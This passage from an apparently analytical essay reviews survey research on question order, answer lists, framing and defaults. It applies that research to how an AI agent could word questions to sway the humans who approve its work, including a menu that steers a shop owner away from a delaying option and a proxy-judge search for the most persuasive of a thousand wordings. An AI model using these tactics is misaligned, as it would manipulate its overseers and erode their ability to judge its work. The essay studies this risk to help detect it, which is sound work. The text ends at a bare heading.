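When the question about Clinton came first, 22.14% of respondents (4.47 + 17.67) gave different answers about the two men, compared with 22.46% (2.55 + 19.91) when the question about Gore came first. That share changed by about a third of a percentage point, although Gore's own rating changed by more than nine points.

One poll of this size could easily miss a real difference of five points. In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) therefore tested the rule on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 people each. They took 66 of these from the Pew Research Center, choosing them without regard to whether they showed an order effect. Across the 66 surveys there were clear order effects and no detectable departure from the equality. Busemeyer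 and Wang (2015) report that when one kind of mixed answer became more common, the other became less common by a similar amount, with a correlation of −0.82 across the 70 surveys.

The evidence is a little weaker than the number of surveys suggests, because a survey in which order hardly matters satisfies the equality almost automatically. *Invariants in probabilistic reasoning*, by Costello and Watts, reproduces the original results, in which only 17 data sets had an order effect above 10 points on the measure used. Departures from the equality stayed small even in those 17, which is the more impressive finding.

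The equality limits what an asker can gain from question order alone, but the gain can still be large. A hundred people who heard the Clinton question first gave about 120 "yes" answers to the two questions together, while a hundred who heard the Gore question first gave about 135. Nearly all the extra approvals came from people who would otherwise have said no to both. An agent that needed two approvals could benefit from this. An agent that wanted the judge to accept its own work and reject a rival's would have less to gain, because under the equality that pair of answers can become more common only if the opposite pair becomes rarer.

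The rule also stops applying when the asker gives new information between the questions. Before asking about each baseball player, Gallup's interviewers explained why he was banned. When Rose came first, 34% of people gave different answers about the two players, compared with 19% when Jackson came first. Wang and Busemeyer argue that we should expect the rule to fail here because people had learned something new between their two answers. Costello and Watts add that the rule doesn't seem to hold when other questions come in between. An AI assistant normally explains things as it talks, so the rule wouldn't apply to most of its conversations.

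### Why the equality might hold

Wang and Busemeyer derived the equality from the mathematics that physicists use for measurements whose order affects the results. In their model, an arrow of length one represents a person's beliefs, and each possible answer is a direction. The chance of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that direction. After the person answers, the arrow turns to point in the direction of the chosen answer, and this new position determines the chances for the next question.

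In their simplified example, the arrow starts closer to "yes" for Gore (a 96% chance of a "yes" if that question comes first) than to "yes" for Clinton (70%). The two "yes" directions are 45 degrees apart, so whichever answer the person gives first, the chance of a "yes" to the other question is 50%. The gap between the two men therefore disappears when each is asked about second. The two chances are equal because, in this geometry, the chance of moving from one direction to another is the same as the chance of moving back.

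This doesn't mean the brain uses quantum physics, a question Busemeyer and Wang set aside. They also say that quantum theory is not the only explanation for order effects. In *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, Kang (2026) proves that a much simpler habit gives the same equality. Suppose a fixed share of people repeat their first answer whatever the second question is, and everyone else answers the second question as if it had come first. Only the people who don't repeat themselves can give two different answers, and the share of them who do so is the same in either order.

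Simple repetition can't fully explain these results. To match the number of mixed answers in the Clinton and Gore poll, about 54% of people would have to repeat their first answer. Each man's rating would then move by 12 points, but Clinton's moved by 5 and Gore's by 9. Simple repetition also can't explain why Gingrich's and Dole's ratings moved apart. But *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* shows that more flexible models of repetition fit the whole collection of surveys about as well as the quantum model. Costello and Watts offer another alternative to the quantum model, in which people reason by ordinary probability with random errors, and the first question primes the second.

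The quantum model also has a problem. People who answer a question, then a different one, and then the first one again usually repeat their original answer. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva, Busemeyer et al., 2014) shows that the standard quantum model cannot produce both this repetition and an order effect at the same time. The equality is therefore best treated as a regularity in survey answers whose cause is still in dispute.

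Kang also tested the equality on a small language model, Qwen3-4B. The model gave nearly the same answer every time for 17 of 18 question pairs, so there was no spread of answers to which the equality could apply. Swapping the answer labels A and B changed the result for four of the 13 pairs that used them.

### First and last in the list

Gallup also often reverses the order in which its interviewers read out the possible answers. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) analysed 548 such experiments from telephone surveys between 1995 and 2000, all with two options. On average, an option gained 2.19 percentage points when it was read last. The last option had a statistically significant advantage in 19.2% of the experiments, and the first option had one in 1.8%.

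The average shift of two points is small, but the shift varied widely. It was 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.6 among those who had been to college. It was larger when the question was hard to understand, when the options were whole sentences, and when the question came late in a long interview. Among people who had been to college, the difficulty of the question made no clear difference to the shift. Many judges of AI work will be well educated, but the questions they face may be much harder than Gallup's.

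In their review *Question and Questionnaire Design*, Krosnick and Presser (2009) found that nearly all the order effects in spoken lists favoured the last options, while written lists favoured the first. They explain both with *satisficing*, or settling for an answer that is good enough. Someone reading a list may stop at the first acceptable option, much as people in a hurry tend to agree with a single statement. Someone listening has no time to think about the first option before the interviewer reads the next, so the last one gets the most thought.

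An agent trying to sway judges would therefore put its favourite option at the top of a list on a screen, or read it last if it were a voice assistant. The extra attention doesn't help an implausible option, because people who think about it for longer may only see its flaws more clearly. Survey researchers deal with order effects partly by giving different people different orders.

### What the list leaves out

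An asker can also change the result by leaving out an answer that some people would have chosen, such as "don't know". Krosnick and Presser describe a survey about nuclear power in which 15% of people chose "don't know" when the first question offered it. Two later questions did not offer it, and only 3% and 4% of people gave no opinion. Most of the people who had chosen "don't know" therefore gave an opinion when that option was missing.

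Krosnick and Presser think pollsters should usually leave out the "don't know" option. People's answers to the later nuclear questions predicted how they voted in a referendum some months afterwards, so they were not just picking at random. Election polls were also closer to the result when interviewers pressed undecided voters to say which way they were leaning.

That argument doesn't carry over well to oversight. A pollster wants to know which way people lean because they will have to vote in the end. A company that asks an employee whether a release is safe can act on a "don't know", for example by asking a colleague to review the login page. If the agent offers only "safe" and "unsafe", an employee who leans slightly one way has to pick that answer, and the company doesn't learn how slight the leaning was.

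A middle option similarly helps people who have made up their minds but don't hold a strong view either way. Krosnick and Presser point out that someone with a neutral attitude can't answer accurately when the only options are "like" and "dislike". Adding "neutral" helps that person, but someone with a mild dislike still has to either overstate it or hide it. People whose views fall near the boundary between two options are also the most likely to answer differently on another occasion. An agent that sets those boundaries can therefore influence what these people choose. A judge with minor reservations may well choose "approve" over "reject", but would probably choose "approve after changes" if it were offered.

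Even a long list can leave out the answer a person would have given unprompted. People tend to choose from the options in front of them, and Krosnick and Presser report that adding "other" generally doesn't help. Omitting an answer that many people would have mentioned can therefore change which answer is most common. In one experiment Krosnick and Presser describe, many more people named crime and violence as the country's most important problem when it was on a list than when they had to answer in their own words, probably because they thought of crime as a local problem until the list suggested otherwise.

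Answer options that list ranges of quantities also affect the answer, because people treat the ranges as information. If an agent asks how long it may run a job and offers "under 1 hour", "1 to 3 hours" and "over 3 hours", a user who has no idea may assume the middle range is normal. Krosnick and Presser recommend asking for the number itself.

### Preselected and recommended answers

An asker can also mark one option as "recommended" or select it in advance. A recommendation is useful when the asker knows more than the judge and shares the judge's goals. It also appeals to judges who are tired or find the question too hard. Krosnick and Presser describe people who skip the thinking and look in the question for a cue to an answer that is easy to choose and defend. The word "recommended" is such a cue, and a judge who follows it can say afterwards that the system advised it.

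Preselecting an answer affects the outcome even when judges don't respond, if the system acts on that answer when time runs out. In the release example, failing to respond meant that the software was released under one question and held back under the other. A default does the same thing openly, and its effect depends mainly on how many judges don't respond. The Gallup experiments varied only the order of the options, so their two-point average can't be used to estimate the size of either effect.

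### One menu

Suppose a coding agent is moving a shop's 12,000 customer records to a new database and finds two different addresses for 40 of the customers. The agent earns more reward if it finishes sooner. It asks the shop's owner, "What should I do about the 40 customers with two addresses?" and offers three answers:

1. Keep the newer address (recommended)
2. Keep the older address
3. Wait while you check them

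The first two answers let the agent continue immediately, and only the third delays it. The agent can make the third answer less likely in several ways without changing the wording of the question.

| What the agent does | Owners it is most likely to affect |
|---|---|
| First asks, "Are you happy with the 11,960 records that are done?" | Those who haven't thought about the matter and answer from what has just come up |
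| Puts "Wait while you check them" at the bottom | Those who stop at the first acceptable answer |
| Leaves out "I don't know, show me some examples" | Those who are unsure and will guess if they have to |
| Leaves out "Keep both addresses for now" | Those who don't want to lose an address but don't want a delay either |
| Leaves out "Ask the customers" | Those who would have thought of it if they had answered in their own words |
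| Marks the newer address as recommended | Those who assume that the agent knows best |
| Preselects the newer address and goes ahead after ten minutes | Those who are away or busy |

An owner who has already decided to check the addresses will choose the third answer in any of these versions. Other owners may never notice that they had any choice beyond old or new addresses. The agent could defend most of the menu, because newer addresses are usually correct and a short list is quicker to read. As with the release questions, a better sign of its motives would be whether the menu changed once the agent was rewarded for correct addresses instead of speed.

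## How large the effects are and what weakens them

The disease problem and the "welfare" experiment are famous because their effects were so large, which makes them a poor guide to ordinary changes of wording. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, are a better guide to the typical effect size.

### From famous cases to averages

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 experiments on political framing. Frames had medium effects on attitudes and emotions, but negligible effects on behaviour. Effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people saw competing frames. By the usual convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Political experiments mostly test emphasis frames. Sahn and colleagues cite a review of 372 such experiments, in which only 10% used equivalency frames.

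The largest collection of experiments on equivalency frames concerns moral questions. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) covers 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described the same options in positive or negative terms. When separate groups read the two versions, their answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average. The difference was similar for students and other people, for online and laboratory experiments, and for questions with and without lives at stake.

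The experiments behind this average are less varied than their number suggests. Of the 243 results that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the disease problem itself, 91 from variants of it, such as versions with a different catastrophe, and only 36 from anything else. Even for the disease problem, the original experiment found an unusually large effect. Its gap between 72% and 22% is equivalent to about 1.35 SD, while the average for the unmodified problem is 0.55 SD.

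Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, tested emphasis frames on 3,318 American adults. Most participants read two short arguments, attributed to an unnamed senator, on terrorism, crime, health care or the economy. For example, the terrorism argument recalled the September 11th attacks and called for more searches of suspicious passengers. Participants then gave their views on federal spending on each of these issues and on poverty. Using archived data from this experiment and a repeat of it, Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, put the average effect of an argument on views about spending on its own issue at 0.10 SD. These paragraph-long arguments moved people less than many single-word changes did in the famous cases.

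The arguments had even less effect on other issues. Hopkins and Mummolo found some spillover to closely related issues, but only for crime and health care. An asker that had framed one question successfully would therefore probably have to start again on the next.

The table converts these effects into verdicts, on the assumptions that 50 of 100 judges would approve under one wording, that their leanings follow a bell curve, and that the other wording shifts every judge's leaning by the same amount.

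| Source | What differed | Effect (SD) | Approvals per hundred, up from 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Disease problem, original experiment | 1.35 | 91 |
| McDonald and colleagues | Disease problem, average | 0.55 | 71 |
| McDonald and colleagues | All moral judgments, average | 0.50 | 69 |
| McDonald and colleagues | The same, corrected for publication bias | 0.22 | 59 |
| Sahn and colleagues | Government priority for a problem | 0.16 | 56 |
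| Bang and colleagues | Spending, after a senator's argument | 0.10 | 54 |

Wording matters most when judges are divided. If 90 of 100 judges would approve anyway, a wording effect of 0.50 SD adds about six approvals, and one of 0.10 SD adds fewer than two.

### Why the averages differ

Publication bias explains part of the difference. Journals are more likely to publish an experiment that finds a clear effect, so the published average is too high. McDonald and colleagues found signs of this: small experiments with weak effects were largely missing, and suspiciously many results fell right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A correction called trim-and-fill adds imaginary experiments until weak and strong results are balanced. It added 93 and cut the average from 0.50 to 0.22 SD, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.28. The correction is rough because small experiments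 can find larger effects for other reasons, such as closer control over what participants read.

The figures in the meta-analysis also imply that true effects vary widely around the average of 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. If they follow a bell curve, about one comparison in six has a true effect above 0.8, and about one in twenty has one in the opposite direction.

The average effect also depends on which material researchers choose. Sahn and colleagues ran a pilot on 16 issues. They kept plastic in fish because it had shown larger effects, and hospitals and schools because they had shown the weakest. In the main experiment, negative wording raised overall concern by 0.54 SD for plastic in fish and by 0.21 to 0.30 SD for the other three issues. Anyone who published only the plastic result could have honestly reported an effect about twice as large as the rest. An AI system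 that tries out wordings can likewise select the ones with the largest effects.

Hopkins and Mummolo picked issues that were already prominent in the news and wrote familiar arguments, so that the arguments would mainly remind people of what they already knew. Many framing experiments use less prominent issues, where an argument may be new to the participant, and researchers can then mistake the effect of new information for the effect of emphasis.

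The remaining difference is between attitudes and decisions. Nabi and colleagues (2019), in *Can Emotions Capture the Elusive Gain-Loss Framing Effect?*, pooled 25 results from 5,772 people and found that messages about gains raised positive emotions by 0.31 SD, while messages about losses raised negative emotions by 0.22 SD. Sahn and colleagues' policy descriptions, which had left approval unchanged, also had no detectable effect on people's willingness to support a petition or volunteer.

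A verdict on AI work resembles both an attitude and an act. It has real consequences, but clicking "approve" takes no more effort than answering a survey. Frames hardly change political behaviour, such as turning out to vote, perhaps because it usually takes effort. If so, the negligible effects on behaviour give little reason to expect people overseeing AI to resist framing. They give more reason if people resist frames because they know that something depends on their choice. The average effects can't separate these explanations.

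### Rival frames, advice and discussion

Hopkins and Mummolo describe emphasis framing with a simple formula. Someone's attitude *A* is the sum of the considerations they hold, each multiplied by a weight:

*A* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub> + ...

Here *c* is how favourable a consideration is and *w* is how heavily it counts at that moment. A frame changes *w* but not *c*.

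Suppose the employee in the release example values the security repair at +3 and the unreviewed login change at −2, and approves the release if the weighted total is above zero. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is 0.5 and the employee approves. A question that mentions waiting customers might shift the weights to 0.7 and 0.3, which raises the total to 1.5. A question that mentions the login change might instead shift them to 0.3 and 0.7, which lowers the total to −0.5, and the employee holds the release back. If the employee hears both questions, the weights may end up roughly equal again.

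On this account, a rival frame should cancel much of the first one's effect, which fits the small effects that Amsalem and Zoizner found under competition. But the rival has to be a good one. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) tested competing frames on adults and students, using questions about urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The effects depended more on the quality of the frames than on how often people saw them, and competition altered the effects without eliminating them. So a debater who gives a weak reply to a well-framed question may not offset the question's effect, even by repeating the reply.

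Reading both wordings at different times doesn't remove the effect either. In some of the experiments that McDonald and colleagues collected, the same people answered the positive and the negative version, and their answers still differed clearly. That effect was 0.67 SD, but it was measured differently and can't be compared with the 0.50 between groups.

Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, found that conversation eliminated the effect of an earlier frame when it included conflicting perspectives, but left the effect in place when everyone shared a perspective. If an agent sends an identically worded question to five judges, letting them talk before they vote may therefore achieve little. Giving some of them the opposite wording first would probably help more.

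Credible advice is another possible remedy. Sahn and colleagues, citing work by Druckman among others, note that political choices often depend less on their content than on which party or group people associate with them. The equivalent for a judge would be a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had read the file. An agent can exploit the same trust by labelling an option "recommended".

### Knowledge and time to think

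According to research that Sahn and colleagues review, positive and negative descriptions have less effect on people who know the subject or have personal experience of it. This is encouraging for oversight by specialists. But the research also found effects when the descriptions were of real and familiar things, such as Covid-19 vaccines, and when people had further information to go on. Having the file open may therefore reduce the effect of a wording without removing it.

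The effect is also usually larger when the figures are lopsided, such as 75% and 25%, than when they are even, unless they are so extreme that both wordings favour the same answer. "409 of 412 tests pass" and "3 of 412 tests fail" may well be that extreme. An agent would have more to gain from its choice of words if 330 tests passed and 82 failed.

General education is a weaker safeguard than knowledge of the subject. More schooling reduced agreement bias and the effect of option order in the American surveys, but the effects in the moral experiments were similar for students and non-students (0.52 and 0.46 SD, a difference that could be due to chance).

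There is less evidence on whether time to think weakens the effect. Sahn and colleagues asked their four questions about each problem in random order, and the effect of the wording was no smaller on the later questions. But the delay was short and filled with other questions, so this doesn't test the effect of a chance to reflect. Druckman and Nelson found that framing effects tend to be short-lived, but this doesn't help a judge who answers as soon as the question appears. A company could therefore ask judges for important verdicts again some days later, without showing them the agent's question a second time.

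### Firmly held attitudes

Survey researchers long assumed that wording mainly affects people who don't care much about the subject. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, expected the same. Strong opinions tend to be extreme, so a slight change in what "yes" means shouldn't alter the answer. Such opinions are also harder to change by argument, and they come to mind easily, so people should rely less on cues in the question.

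In 27 split-ballot experiments in American telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984, interviewers followed each question by asking how strongly people felt, how important the issue was to them or how certain they were. This gave 31 comparisons between people with stronger and weaker attitudes. Changes to the wording, order or answer options had a smaller effect on people with stronger attitudes in 15 comparisons and a larger effect in 16.

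| Experiment | Effect on people with firmer attitudes (points) | Effect on the others (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "Forbid" or "allow" speeches against democracy, 1983 | 17.0 | 18.9 |
| The same, 1984 | 21.7 | −0.1 |
| Order of two abortion questions, 1979 | 10.1 | 28.1 |
| The same, July 1983 | 25.0 | 22.0 |
| Agree/disagree or a choice of two statements about crime, 1975 | 16.9 | 9.7 |
| Middle option on marijuana penalties offered or not, 1976 | 9.5 | 23.2 |

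The first abortion experiment seemed to confirm the expectation that question wording affects people with firmer attitudes less, but three repeats and a similar experiment on trade did not. Krosnick and Schuman attributed the first result to chance. The expectation did hold for offering a middle option, which affected people with weaker attitudes more in all three experiments that tested it. Excluding those three experiments, the firmer group was less affected in only 12 of 28 comparisons.

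These comparisons are less precise than the main effects because each one splits the sample again. In one experiment on oil supplies, the order of the answers shifted responses by 8.9 points among people who felt certain and 18.3 points among those who felt uncertain, but the certain group was so close to unanimous that it had little room to move. Data like these could fail to reveal a modest protective effect, though a large and dependable one would have shown up.

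This result seems to conflict with the research on attribute wordings, such as "80% pass" and "20% fail", where strong attitudes did reduce the effect. Perhaps people can be certain about a subject without having decided the exact question they are asked. Someone may be sure that speeches against democracy are harmful but not have decided whether the law should forbid them. In the release example, an employee may feel strongly that colleagues should review every change, but not know whether one missing review is a reason to block. A company would be unwise to assume that wording can't sway a judge who reports being certain.

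### How far a paid judge resembles a survey respondent

Almost all of this evidence comes from people who had no stake in their answers. Wording should matter less to a trained, paid judge, who has the evidence at hand, knows something about the subject and may have to defend the verdict afterwards. In a debate, the judge also hears from an opponent. If wording works partly through emotion, its effect should be smaller for test results and program changes, which are unlikely to make anyone as angry as contaminated fish.

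Other differences suggest that wording could sway judges more than survey respondents. Americans in 2011 had been hearing about terrorism for ten years, while a judge may never have thought about a particular software library before being asked about it. The judge's question may also be much harder than a pollster's, and the judge may have dozens more to answer. Outside a debate, the asker may be the only one describing the matter to the judge, whereas survey respondents at least hear rival descriptions of public issues from politicians and the news.

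It seems reasonable to guess that an ordinary change of wording shifts a competent judge's answer to a close question by 0.1 to 0.3 SD. The effect of the senator's arguments is near the bottom of that range, and the corrected average for moral judgments is near the middle. This guess applies only to people. Bang and colleagues gave language models only a demographic profile and had them answer as survey respondents. The senator's arguments moved one model by 0.64 SD and another by 0.45 SD, compared with 0.10 SD for people.

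Druckman (2001) notes that some scholars take the existence of framing effects as evidence that citizens are incompetent. Amsalem and Zoizner conclude from the average effects they found that citizens are more competent than some scholars think. But oversight can go wrong even with competent judges, because small effects add up when an asker puts many questions to them. If an agent submits a thousand borderline releases and its wording shifts verdicts by only 0.10 SD, the judges will approve about forty more of them.

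## What an optimizer gains by searching for the best wording

The estimate of forty extra approvals per thousand borderline releases assumes that the agent has only one favourable wording. A survey experiment also compares only two or three versions of a question, which researchers usually choose to test an idea. An AI system could instead write a thousand versions, try them all on a *proxy judge* (a model that predicts human answers), and show a person only the one that scored best.

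Nobody has measured how much an asker would gain by searching for the best wording of questions about AI work. An estimate based on assumed figures can only illustrate the possible gain.

### The best of a thousand wordings

Imagine that judges are evenly divided, so half of them say yes to a question in average wording. Other wordings shift their leanings slightly towards yes or no. Suppose these shifts follow a bell curve around zero with a spread of *s*. A wording picked at random then gains nothing on average, but the best of *K* wordings has an expected gain of

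*s* × *m*(*K*)

Here *m*(*K*) is how many standard deviations above average the highest of *K* random draws from a bell curve tends to be. It is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

If *s* is 0.10 SD, roughly the average effect of the senator's arguments in Hopkins and Mummolo's experiment, the best of 1,000 wordings shifts judges by 0.32 SD, which raises approval from 50% to 63%. These results depend heavily on *s*, for which there are only indirect estimates.

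| Spread of wording effects (*s*) | Approval with the best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 SD | 52% | 53% | 54% |
| 0.10 SD | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| 0.30 SD | 68% | 77% | 83% |

The smallest of these spreads comes from political advertising. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed a complete archive of tests that American campaigns had run on 617 ads. After allowing for chance, they found that the ads' effects on voting intentions had a spread of 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the election, or at most 0.03 SD. The effects of different question wordings may well vary more, because campaigns only pay to test ads they already think are good, and an ad has to compete with everything else a voter knows about the candidates.

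McDonald and colleagues' collection of moral experiments implies the largest spread. That spread is probably too high for this purpose, because the experiments differed in their scenarios and participants as well as their wording.

Larger searches bring diminishing returns. With *s* at 0.10 SD, going from 1,000 wordings to a million raises approval only from 63% to 69%. Wordings written by one AI system will also tend to resemble each other, which leaves less variety to choose from. If the effects of any two wordings were correlated at 0.5, the best of 1,000 would get 59% approval instead of 63%.

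### Why an asker would use a proxy

An asker that already knew which wordings work wouldn't need to search, but the advertising study suggests that this is hard to know in advance. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues took features such as an ad's tone, emotional appeal and messenger from academic theories and campaign staff's hunches, then checked whether they predicted how well the ad persuaded people. In 38 of 39 comparisons, the result changed from one set of elections to another. Their simulations suggest that a typical Senate campaign should therefore spend 10% to 13% of its media budget on experiments.

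Campaigns can't search very widely for the best ad, since each one costs about $15,000 to produce. The experiments in the archive compared about four ads each. An AI system can produce another wording for almost no money.

Testing the wordings on people would still be expensive. If *s* is 0.10 SD, the true approval rates of different wordings vary by about 4 percentage points around 50%. With 50 people per wording, chance makes the measured rates vary by about 7 points, so the results would correlate only about 0.5 with the true effects. Even this rough test of 1,000 wordings would take 50,000 people and cost $125,000 at the advertising study's price of $2.50 per person. A language model could answer the same questions for a tiny fraction of that.

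How much of the gain survives depends on the correlation *r* between the proxy's scores and the real effects. A wording that scores 3.24 standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected real effect of only *r* times 3.24 standard deviations, because part of its high score is error. The expected gain becomes

*r* × *s* × *m*(*K*)

With *r* at 0.5, the best of 1,000 wordings gets 56% approval, about what an asker would get by trying 12 wordings with a perfect proxy. With *r* at 0.85, the best of 1,000 gets 61% approval.

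### "Welfare" and the bell curve

The bell curve is an assumption, and the most famous wording experiment doesn't fit it. The 1985 gap between "welfare" and "assistance to the poor" equals about 1.24 SD. With *s* at 0.10 SD, the best and worst of 1,000 wordings would differ by only about 0.65 SD, and two wordings picked at random would differ by 1.24 SD about once in a billion billion pairs. The welfare example is famous because it is extreme, but no realistic number of experiments would turn up a gap that large if the bell curve were right.

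If *s* were 0.30 SD, such a gap would be much more common, occurring in about one pair of wordings in 300. But the average difference between two wordings would then be about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the effect of the word "freedom" in any country that Silber and colleagues studied.

A better explanation may be that the effects of wording are heavy-tailed, meaning that most wordings do almost nothing and a few do a great deal. The table keeps *s* at 0.10 SD and shows the approval rate an asker would reach in a typical search under a bell curve and under a common heavy-tailed curve (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom).

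| Wordings tried | Bell curve | Heavy-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56% | 55% |
| 100 | 60% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 75% |

A researcher who compared ten wordings could hardly tell the two curves apart, but an asker that tried a thousand would gain about twice as much under the heavy-tailed curve as under the other. Under the heavy-tailed curve, a gap as large as the one for "welfare" appears in about one pair of wordings in 2,000. That rate is plausible, since "welfare" is the best-known example from decades of surveys.

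Heavy tails do occur in a related kind of search. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 1,500 experiments in which Microsoft tested changes to its search engine, Bing, on some of its users. A few changes had much larger effects than the rest, and the tails were even heavier than those of the curve in the table. The paper also shows that when tails are this heavy, many small tests are more useful than a few large ones, because even a small test will reveal a huge effect. Similarly, a fairly crude proxy might be enough to find a word as powerful as "welfare". But changing a search engine is very different from changing a question, so the Bing results show only that heavy tails are possible.

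Heavy tails could also come from mixing different questions. Perhaps a few questions are very sensitive to wording and most are hardly affected by it. The asker would then gain little from trying a thousand versions of an insensitive question and would do better to look for a sensitive one.

The other main explanation, from Smith, is that the two wordings ask about partly different things. If large gaps arise only when the subject changes, the bell curve may still describe true paraphrases. This would be better for oversight, because a reviewer who checked that each version asked the same thing could block the largest gains. Without that check, an asker who generates a thousand supposed paraphrases and keeps the one with the most approvals would quite likely pick one that changed the question.

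Some evidence suggests that a change in wording can have a large effect without obviously changing the subject. The two versions of the disease problem are close to equivalent, yet under the bell curve only about one pair in 10,000 would have an effect as large as their average of 0.55 SD. *SurveyMan* (2014) describes a survey in which 150 people rated how odd or even various numbers were, and different people saw slightly different wordings. For the numbers 463, 158 and 2, wordings that looked equivalent produced substantially different answers. The survey was small and involved many comparisons, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Still, a reviewer who checks only for changes of meaning would probably miss some of the wordings that affect answers.

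### Several questions and several judges

A 13-point gain on one verdict has a proportionally larger effect when a decision depends on several verdicts. Suppose a company releases its software only if a judge says yes to three sub-questions: whether the tests cover the new code, whether the login change is harmless and whether the three failed tests can wait. If the answers are independent and each has a 50% chance of being yes, the release goes out 12.5% of the time. If the asker raises each chance to 63%, that rate doubles to about 25%.

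The same thing happens when the individual questions aren't close. With ten sub-questions and a 90% chance of a yes to each, all ten get a yes 35% of the time. A shift of 0.32 SD raises the chance of a yes to each question to only 95%, but the chance of ten yeses to 57%.

These figures are too high if one judge answers all the sub-questions, because a lenient judge tends to say yes to several of them. If the answers always agree, three questions are no harder to pass than one, and the asker gains 13 points overall.

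Asking more people reduces the effect of mistakes that judges make individually, since those tend to cancel out. It doesn't remove the effect of wording if everyone on the panel reads the same version, because that wording pushes them all in the same direction.

| Judges on the panel | Chance of a majority for yes, average wording | Chance of a majority for yes, best of 1,000 wordings |
|---|---|---|
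| 1 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 50% | 69% |
| 9 | 50% | 79% |
| 101 | 50% | over 99% |

The usual argument for panels uses the same arithmetic. If each of nine judges had a 63% chance of being right, the majority would be right 79% of the time. The majority vote of a larger panel more reliably reflects which way its members lean, even when the wording caused them to lean that way.

If all nine judges had to agree, approvals would still be rare, but the asker would gain more in relative terms by searching for the best wording. Unanimous approvals would rise from about 2 in 1,000 to 15 in 1,000.

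### Language models as stand-ins for judges

Researchers already use language models in place of survey respondents, typically by describing a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old man who votes Republican, and asking it to answer as that person would. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). The simulated effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, and were at least as accurate as human forecasters' predictions.

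*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, mentions a set of 156 experiments in psychology and management where the correlation was only about 0.5. The models overestimated the size of the effects in both sets. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) reports a similar pattern for an experiment on how accurate people think information is. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes varied from one model to another.

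Bang and colleagues ran the test closest to an asker's problem. They simulated Hopkins and Mummolo's experiment with 400 artificial respondents for each of the senator's arguments. The simulated effects correlated with the human effects at 0.85 for one open model, Qwen3.8-27B, and at 0.59 for another, Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

A correlation of 0.85 in that test doesn't mean that Qwen could rank wordings of a question equally well. The test covered 20 effects, one for each combination of four arguments and five spending questions. A model could do well just by predicting that an argument about terrorism affects views on terrorism spending more than views on health care. An asker needs to know which of a thousand questions about the same release will get the most approvals, and those questions differ much less from one another.

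Language models also respond to wording differently from people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier research which found that models don't share people's response biases, such as the tendency to agree, and that they react to changes of wording that don't affect human answers. *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) reports that simulated people answer differently when researchers rephrase the prompt without changing its meaning. An *r* of 0.5 for wordings of a single question is therefore a guess, and the true figure may well be lower.

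More capable models are not always better stand-ins for people. In one of Bang and colleagues' surveys, party allegiance explained 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as it did among real people, compared with 3.2 and 4.3 times for the two smaller open models. This shows that a strong model can still produce caricatures, although the survey covered political opinions rather than reactions to wording.

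Training on human data helps more reliably. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). Their best model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 36% better in studies that were not in its training data.

An AI system that has worked for a company for some time could have even better data, such as a record of every question it has asked and how the judge answered. Dezfouli and colleagues did something similar when they trained an adversary on a model of people's choices. The reward model in ordinary chatbot training is also a kind of proxy judge, so training is in effect a search for persuasive wordings, even if nobody asked for one.

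### Why rank order matters more than size

Qwen's simulated respondents overreacted sixfold to the senator's arguments, which would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how much an argument matters. But an asker only needs to know which wording is best, and a proxy that multiplied every effect by six would still rank that wording first.

Bang and colleagues also tried richer descriptions, which gave each simulated person stable values and a few views that differed from their party's. On Qwen, this reduced the average effect from 0.64 SD to between 0.39 and 0.48 SD, closer to the human figure. The correlation with the human results stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, so these more realistic respondents would have been no better for an asker. On Gemma, the richer descriptions raised the correlation from 0.59 to about 0.70.

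The size of wording's effect matters more to people trying to prevent manipulation. A company that wants to know whether wording could change its release decisions can't learn that from a proxy that exaggerates the effect several times over. But it could still use the proxy's ranking to check on an agent, by generating 99 alternative wordings of each question the agent asks and having the proxy rank all 100. If the agent chose its words without regard to the verdict, its wording should rank in the top ten about one time in ten. An agent whose wording ranked there nearly every time would be worth investigating, although clear wordings might also happen to get more approvals.

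### A search finds the proxy's mistakes

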